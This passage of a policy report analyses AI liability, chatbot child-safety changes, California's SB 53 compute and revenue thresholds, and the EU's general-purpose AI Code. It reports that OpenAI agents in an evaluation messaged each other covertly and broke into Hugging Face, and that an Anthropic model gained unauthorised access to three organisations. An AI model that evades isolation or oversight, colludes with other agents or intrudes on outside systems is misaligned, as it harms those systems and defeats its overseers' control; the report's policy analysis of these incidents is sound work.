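| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | California had passed its law, and senators had proposed a federal ban |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages across ChatGPT | California's law had just taken effect |

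Lawsuits could explain the timing of the first two changes and of OpenAI's parental controls. But engineers can't build a separate model in three days, so Character.AI must have started that work before the Texas suit. Garcia's complaint indicates that the app stopped being rated suitable for 12-year-olds around August 2024, after her son's death but before she sued. The company may have been responding to the death or expecting litigation.

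Publicity is the best explanation for Meta's change. The leaked rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025) describes the scrutiny that followed. But a senator opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report, so political pressure began almost as soon as the bad press.

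The new state laws account well for crisis protocols and break reminders, but less well for age restrictions, because California did not require Character.AI to exclude minors or OpenAI to estimate ages. Character.AI attributed its decision to exclude minors to news reports and to questions from regulators, safety experts and parents. The company had little reason to doubt that its app was a companion chatbot under California law, so uncertainty about that category does not explain the ban well. Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation, and the *Garcia* order five months earlier had made liability look more likely.

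It is hard to say how much safer users became. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%, but the company wrote and scored the test itself. Excluding minors from Character.AI protects them only if the age checks work and the minors don't move to a less careful service. Character.AI could also reverse the policy. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for legal duties in place of such voluntary commitments.

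### Does liability for knowledge discourage testing?

A company's internal warnings can become evidence against it. Garcia said in her complaint that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company with fewer test results would be easier to defend. California's law gives operators a similar reason not to find out users' ages, because an operator owes the extra duties only to users it knows are minors.

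But ignorance is a good defence only where the law requires actual knowledge. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and a company that never looked can fail that test. In *Bouck*, Meta pointed out that software, not a person, had reviewed the fraudulent advertisements. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim it "had no idea what was going on". Goldman objects that the judge did not seriously examine when automated screening gives a company knowledge of what was screened. A chatbot company is in a weaker position than CompuServe was, because its own model produces the text, whereas CompuServe carried an outside firm's newsletter.

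Ignorance is a more useful defence when a claim concerns a particular user. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman was planning (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a stalking case, the company said it suspended the alleged stalker's account on the day it first learned of the situation, while the victim's lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). These disputes could discourage a company from monitoring conversations, but they give it much less reason to skip tests before release, because those tests reveal general dangers that more than 20 lawsuits have already made foreseeable.

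Safety work can also help a defendant. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled for the company in a defamation case. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it did so partly because OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false statements showed that the company had not been negligent. The court also relied on ChatGPT's warnings to users. A state trial court's ruling carries limited weight elsewhere.

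Companies' conduct since then provides mixed evidence. OpenAI chose to estimate users' ages, although this gives it the knowledge that triggers duties in California. Garcia had listed the absence of age checks as a defect, so not knowing users' ages also carried legal risk. Two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI also published its estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. But outsiders see only what a company publishes, not the tests it decided against running. Two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that company lawyers had restricted research into harm to children in virtual reality, which Meta denied. Their account concerns a different product, but it describes the behaviour that the *Zeran* judges feared.

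From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. They will not have to count the users in crisis whom their systems missed. The coordinated California cases may produce better evidence about testing before release, if they reach the stage at which OpenAI must hand over its testing records, except those its lawyers can keep confidential.

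## Frontier AI laws: computing power, revenue and internal use

Laws on frontier models set numerical thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and, in California, for the developer's revenue. A court deciding whether a chatbot is a product, by contrast, has to look at how the chatbot works and what went wrong. Numerical thresholds avoid most arguments over words such as "therapy" and "companion". But a developer near a threshold still has to decide what to count toward it, and some of the most capable models now take less computing power to train than the threshold.

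### Two tests in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has one test for models and another for companies. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt.

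Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law if its largest training run used 9 × 10^25 operations.

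Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

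| Duty | Who has it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish basic facts about a model on release | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
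| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Protect risk staff who report catastrophic dangers | All frontier developers | Foundation models of any size |

The last row differs because the whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own, wider definition of catastrophic risk. The law therefore protects an employee who manages safety risks at a frontier developer and reports a danger from a model, even if the model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

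The revenue test leaves little room for doubt about a company's own revenue, which it knows from last year's accounts. It is harder to tell which other companies are "affiliates" whose revenue also counts, because that depends on control. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if a technology giant controls it, but probably not if the giant only holds a minority stake. SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without the required report breaks the law but doesn't face these penalties.

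### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes both as inspired by SB 53, though neither copies it exactly. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A company that operates nationally has to classify itself under each law, and a weakness in California's definition may recur in laws modelled on it.

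The EU's threshold for its systemic-risk class is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's. The EU has no revenue test for this class.

The two thresholds also have different legal effects. In California, any model above 10^26 counts as a frontier model. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10^25 must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. This lets the EU correct more mistakes, but providers there can be less sure how their models will be classified, whether they are above or below the threshold.

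### Counting one model near the line

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate that training a model on one token (a word or part of a word) takes about six operations for each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 300 billion parameters for each token. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict 40 trillion tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, it writes 30 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the most useful 10 trillion.

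| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 300 billion × 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Writing attempted answers | 2 × 300 billion × 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Learning from the useful answers | 6 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model exceeds California's threshold only if the developer counts the computing used for the model's attempts. Without it, the total is 9 × 10^25. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, and the model learns from its attempts, so including them is the more natural reading. However, a developer whose records cover only the learning steps could still honestly report a figure below the threshold.

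The developer's plans also affect when its duties begin. If it meant to pass 10^26 operations from the outset, it became a frontier developer when pretraining started. If it decided to add the extra reinforcement learning only after seeing good early results, it became one when it made that decision, perhaps a few weeks before release.

Now suppose the developer distils the model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model uses 60 billion parameters per token and learns from 20 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which the first model generated. There are three plausible totals for the computing power used.

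| What the developer counts | Operations | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor's own training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The above, plus writing the 5 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| The above, plus training the first model | 1.18 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, count the computing power used to generate synthetic data, so the successor is probably just over the EU threshold. In California, the answer depends on whether the successor is a new model or a modification of "a preceding foundation model". It looks new if the developer starts from random weights, but more like a modification if the developer removes parts of the first model and retrains the rest. In the second case, the first model's training would count, even though the two methods could produce equally capable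 models.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation's computing cost exceeded $5 million. Such a rule avoids the argument about modification, but it requires developers to estimate the cost of computing they may have done on their own chips. Later amendments brought the law closer to SB 53.

### When another company modifies the model

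Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in the example, the limit is 3.6 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

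The modifier often does not know how much computing power the original model took. If the modifier cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead, so for a systemic-risk model the limit becomes a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24). That is roughly one eleventh of the true limit in this case. A company with poor information may therefore take on duties that a better-informed competitor would not have.

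California's definition also protects most firms that modify existing models, because a firm must have used the computing power itself to count as a frontier developer. A start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model with 10^24 operations does not seem to qualify, even though the combined total is above 10^26.

This wording may leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company continues the training with another 6 × 10^25. The final model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26. On a literal reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on it. In the EU, the second company would be a provider, since it used as much computing power as the first. This situation could arise without either company planning it, because people continue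 to train open models for many ordinary reasons.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In 2025 the debate was mostly about developers deliberately avoiding the laws' thresholds, using tactics such as the scattered training and distillation that Yew and colleagues described. Outside analysts could not agree that year on whether any model had passed 10^26 operations, because developers rarely published how much computing power they had used in training.

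Anthropic gave some of the missing information on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

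A company that had trained only models like these would not be a frontier developer, however large its revenue. But Kaplan said "most", so some models may be larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26 and that several of its Opus models did not.

Suppose a company with $5 billion in revenue has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and four others with between 4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25. The largest model makes it a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it must publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only that model. The company can release the other four without a transparency report and need not send the state its assessments of how staff use them. If one of the four causes a critical safety incident, the law encourages but does not require the company to report it. Only the whistleblower protections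 cover all five models. If the four are modified versions of the largest one, however, they are probably frontier models too.

The unregulated models could also be the more dangerous ones. Nesov estimated that training methods new in 2026 might improve a model as much as tripling its computing power would. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model as capable as an older one that took 3 × 10^26. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would cover the older model but not the new one.

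A developer could do this without any legal motive. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations then costs about $140 million, and cutting a run from 3 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 saves nearly $300 million. The legal duties the developer also avoids, mostly writing and publishing documents, would cost far less. Economic models predict that some firms will stay just below a clear threshold, but a developer may also train an AI model just below it simply to save money on computing.

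There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid SB 53. The federal bill it circulated in 2026 set a threshold of 10^25 operations, which would have covered at least as many of its models as California's threshold does. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to stay below California's threshold, although the bill would also have overridden parts of state law.

The disclosure also does not show that the smaller models received less testing. A company can publish the same safety report for every model, and SB 53 accepts a system card, which many developers already release with a model, as the required report. But the state can enforce some rules, such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, only for frontier models. Ziosi describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and California will collect less of that evidence if capable models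 continue to be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Legislators made it hard to change which developers the law covers. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that late amendments to the bill excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation. Instead, the state's technology department sends the legislature recommended changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department accepted public comments for the first review only until June 2026, six months before Anthropic's figures came out.

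### Models used only inside a company

Before releasing a new model, a company may use it internally for months, for example to write code or run experiments. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use is therefore not deployment and does not trigger a transparency report.

Large frontier developers' frameworks must also explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The frameworks must describe how developers review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so it's unclear whether the term covers a model that 20 researchers run around the clock or one that 5,000 employees consult occasionally.

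These developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. Developers only have to report assessments they have done, so what the state learns depends heavily on how many assessments the company's own framework requires.

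The AI Act uses two terms for the moment when duties begin. A provider "places on the market" a system or model by first supplying it in the EU for distribution or use. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own first use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own staff can have duties without selling anything. But this second term applies only to AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models take on duties by placing them on the market.

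The recitals partly close this gap by treating a provider's own model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. They make an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected.

If a laboratory uses a model only to write training code for its commercial chatbot, it could argue that no customer ever touches the model. A regulator could reply that the internal work is essential because the laboratory could not have built the chatbot without it. If all the staff who use the model are in San Francisco, the laboratory can also argue that nothing happened in the EU. California's rule is clearer. A large developer must cover the model in its framework only if training took more than 10^26 operations.

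### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In an August investigation, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It is hard to determine which of SB 53's duties applied.

OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, but SB 53's incident rules apply only if the agents ran on a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a highly capable model is not necessarily above that threshold. Even if the agents' model was above it, OpenAI did not need to publish a transparency report before running the model in its own evaluation, because that was not deployment.

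A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

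A break-in at a software platform can be serious without meeting any of the first three descriptions. The fourth comes closest, but it excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its evaluation to test hacking, so the exclusion might not apply if agents also deceived the company to escape their isolation, which seems to be a different behaviour. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the agents' secret messages amounted to deception and whether they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

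A large frontier developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to isolating agents during tests, a lapse could be a violation even if nobody is hurt. A company could reduce this legal risk by committing to less.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the allegation that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. General liability law already covers foreseeable harm and inadequate safeguards, and it applies to models of any size. In a claim on that basis, the state would not have to argue over operation counts, but it would have to prove fault.

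OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Such a request is weak evidence that a company is willing to bear costs, since it may expect stricter rules anyway and would prefer its competitors to face them too. Two days after the lawsuit, the state published its own recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing during training and development as well as deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopted them, a company would have much less reason to argue about whether a model was deployed or only under evaluation.

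### The dispute over a federal line

In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It classified models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

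At the prices assumed earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can afford that, but the sum is several times what a typical firm in the German start-up study had raised from private investors. The phrase "most of Silicon Valley" therefore seems too strong for now, at least for companies that train models rather than buy access to them. But Sacks's point gets stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same training run will cost under $4 million after four years.

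Raising the threshold to 10^26 to protect those start-ups would leave out some models that recently led the field, according to Kaplan's figures. A revenue test protects small companies more directly, since a start-up with $5 million in revenue stays exempt however cheap computing becomes.

AI safety advocates also criticized the same bill, arguing that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Part of the dispute was about a "risk threshold", which concerns how much harm a model might do rather than how much computing power it took to train. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic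 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement in full and considers the threshold too high.

A high harm threshold can offset a low compute threshold. A law with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many more models than SB 53 does, but if its duties still depended on a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the developers of most of those models might have very little to report.

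The bill also added doubt about which law would apply. Cimino said that common federal standards made sense for incident reporting and the public disclosure of testing, both central to SB 53. A developer deciding in October how to prepare for California's rules had to consider that Congress might replace them. SB 53's safe harbour offers partial protection. If the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal standard that is at least as strict on incidents, a developer that meets it also satisfies California's reporting rule. The safe harbour helps a company that is already covered, but not one that is unsure of its operation count.

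### Tests other than computing power

When the technology department reviews the definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can determine before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does fairly well on the first criterion because developers plan long training runs in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, then reworked the estimate with a quarter of that figure after the disclosure. That change moved the figure from well above California's threshold to below it.

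| Test | Can the developer know before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Only with the company's records | What to count in later training and distillation |
| Capability tests | No | Yes, with access to the model | Whether the test drew out the model's full ability |
| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only with the raw model and the test text | Later training changes ability but not this measure |
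| Company revenue | Yes | Largely, from accounts | Which affiliates count |
| AI's share of the company's research | No | Only from inside the company | How to credit work that people and AI share |

Capability tests track a model's danger much more closely than computing power does. A law based on them would cover a small model with strong hacking skills and leave out a large one that is good only at translation. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to set capability thresholds in their frameworks, but each company chooses its own.

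A legal line based on capability would create a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose a law covered any model that completed at least half of a set of 40 hacking tasks. A model might complete 19 with basic tools and 23 with better ones, so the tester's effort would decide its category. Chance would also affect the result, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would quite often score anywhere from 42% to 58% on 40 tasks. Both effects make benchmark shopping possible.

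Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Because loss is measured before reinforcement learning, a company could use that training to make a model far more capable and still report the same loss. The figure also depends on which text the company uses for the test.

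If legal duties apply to a company as a whole, there is no need to classify each of its models. The Governor of California now proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. Under that proposal, the four smaller models in the earlier example would also need to meet the standards. It would be less clear which firms count as AI companies, since the term could include a bank that fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' questions. Sacks's objection would be stronger, because the standards would cover companies whose models don't reach even 10^25 operations.

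A law could also classify companies by what happens inside them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic offers these measures as information for the public, not as legal categories. AI's share of research would be difficult to use as a legal boundary. If a researcher has an idea, one agent writes the code, a second checks it and the researcher approves the result, a company could defend almost any percentage as AI's share.

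California may soon need a boundary of this kind, because its November recommendations include power to cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A company might argue that it falls outside that description because one engineer approves each design, even if the engineer has never rejected one.

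## General-purpose AI in Europe: signing, refusing and withholding

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations usually knows that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to it. It may not know how to meet them, because the Act describes them only in general terms. The EU tried to reduce this uncertainty with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

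### What a signature offers

Signing the Code is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only the few whose models pose systemic risk. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways.

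The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it also treats signatories that need time to carry out all their commitments as acting in good faith. A company that does not sign must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also get more requests for information and model access.

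Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though a court could still find that it has not complied. This is close to a safe harbour, but weaker than the protection from meeting an official European standard, which creates a legal presumption of compliance.

The Code also does not specify whether a particular developer's model poses systemic risk. A developer that is unsure can still sign the safety chapter if it names the models it will apply the chapter to, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. Signing is therefore easier to reverse than most compliance decisions, so a company has less to gain by waiting, though a public withdrawal would be embarrassing.

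### Assigning and funding responsibility for risk

Commitment 8, in the safety chapter, requires a company to decide who is responsible for systemic risk and to give those people what they need. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities. Suppose a developer is preparing a model that might help people break into computer networks. It could divide them as follows:

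- **risk ownership**: the head of research manages the hacking risk, including the tests and any fixes;
- **support and monitoring**: a chief risk officer helps with that work and keeps track of it;
- **assurance**: an internal auditor reports on whether the process is working;
- **oversight**: a committee of the board supervises the other three.

The company must describe this division in its published or internal safety framework, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the hacking tests need 200 chips for two weeks, they cost about $134,000 at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. A head of research who is responsible for the risk can learn little about it if a product team keeps the chips needed for the tests.

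Paying for those chips is safety investment, whereas writing down the four roles is mostly compliance spending. The Code requires "appropriate" resources but sets no minimum, so two signatories could spend very different amounts and both claim to comply. The Commission published its study of how to interpret Commitment 8 in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, so signatories had agreed to a text whose meaning was still partly unsettled.

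### Three decisions and the reasons for them

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some gave reasons other than legal certainty. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. He also said it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Google signed but complained that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

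On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures going far beyond the Act. Only the first complaint is about uncertainty, since a company that objects that a measure goes too far has understood it well enough to object. Kaplan did not express doubt in either complaint about how the Act classifies Meta's models.

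Meta cited uncertainty when it refused to sign the Code of Practice, although the code was meant to reduce uncertainty. Meta could argue that signing would give it a second text to interpret, and the questions about Commitment 8 give that argument some support. But Meta still had to comply with the Act, and without the code it had to design its own proof of compliance. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the company had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI for stifling innovation. In June 2026, Meta was also the only major American developer still resisting federal review of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). A general reluctance to accept outside scrutiny would explain both refusals, though Meta may have had separate reasons for each.

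xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a post on X in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. xAI thus accepted the chapter that asks for the most safety work and turned down the two that mainly concern documents and training data. Its partial refusal looks like an objection to known duties, with little sign of uncertainty.

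Meta might also reduce its duties by publishing its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Publishing weights could therefore save Meta some paperwork on a small model, but would probably change very little for a frontier model. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, it had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that this choice would decide Meta's duties under the Act, which probably overstates its effect for a frontier model.

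### Did signing change the safety work?

There is little evidence that signing the EU's GPAI Code changed safety practices. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI described how its work on safety, security and transparency aligns with the Code. A company can write such a description by matching its existing practices to the Code's headings. To show an effect, OpenAI would have to identify a test it added, a team it enlarged or a release it delayed because of a commitment it had signed.

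It is also unclear whether the Code led firms to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had frameworks before the Code existed, and Meta, which never signed, published one in February 2025. The Code most plausibly influenced xAI, which replaced a draft framework with a fuller version in August 2025, about three weeks after announcing that it would sign. But xAI had promised a framework at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the Code may have affected the timing more than the decision to publish. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish frameworks, which makes any later change hard to attribute to Europe.

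In the summer of 2026, a year after OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Code's commitments, as the two companies carried them out, did not prevent these serious incidents, but the incidents do not show how many other failures the commitments prevented. Comparing safety staff and computing power before and after July 2025, at signatories and at Meta, would be much more informative, but the companies do not publish those figures.

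### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum fine is €4.5 billion. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

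The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose and whether they posed systemic risk. It also expected them to have signed the Code or followed its three chapters in another way, he writes. A provider that had put off classifying its models for a year would have had little to send back.

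The office does not seem to have chosen which companies to question based on whether they had signed the Code. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had received questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately respond to Euractiv. The Commission has announced no fine or order against Meta or xAI for staying outside all or part of the Code.

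OpenAI and Anthropic both received formal information requests despite having signed. The AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the office had been in close dialogue with some providers and so had not questioned every one. Signing may still help a company build that kind of relationship.

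Bot Mutiny reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents at all, which the Code cannot resolve. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) notes that providers still partly define "frontier" and "safe" through their own criteria, and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The office can therefore read a company's test results without learning why the company considered them sufficient.

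### Products withheld from Europe

A company can offer a product in Europe without signing the Code, or it can withhold the product. Meta and Apple have both withheld products there and blamed EU laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | Law the company blamed | Length of the delay | What had changed by launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Data protection law | Nine months after the announcement, Meta's licence still excluded EU developers | No launch for those developers by then |
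| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | Digital Markets Act | About five months, to March 2025 | More languages; Apple named no change in the law |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | Digital Markets Act | Open-ended; not available in early November 2026 | No launch yet |

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its difficulty was with data protection. A month earlier, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta had paused a plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta had no doubt that data protection law covered it, but did not know what regulators would let it do. It still planned to release the models in Britain, which had kept almost the same law. This suggests that the regulators' conduct mattered more to Meta than the law's wording.

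From September 2024, Meta's licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal Llama models, and Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. But the licence let Europeans use products that other companies had built with those models, so the exclusion did not remove whatever risk the models posed to European users. For example, an American company could sell a Llama-based image tool in Paris that a Paris start-up was not allowed to build.

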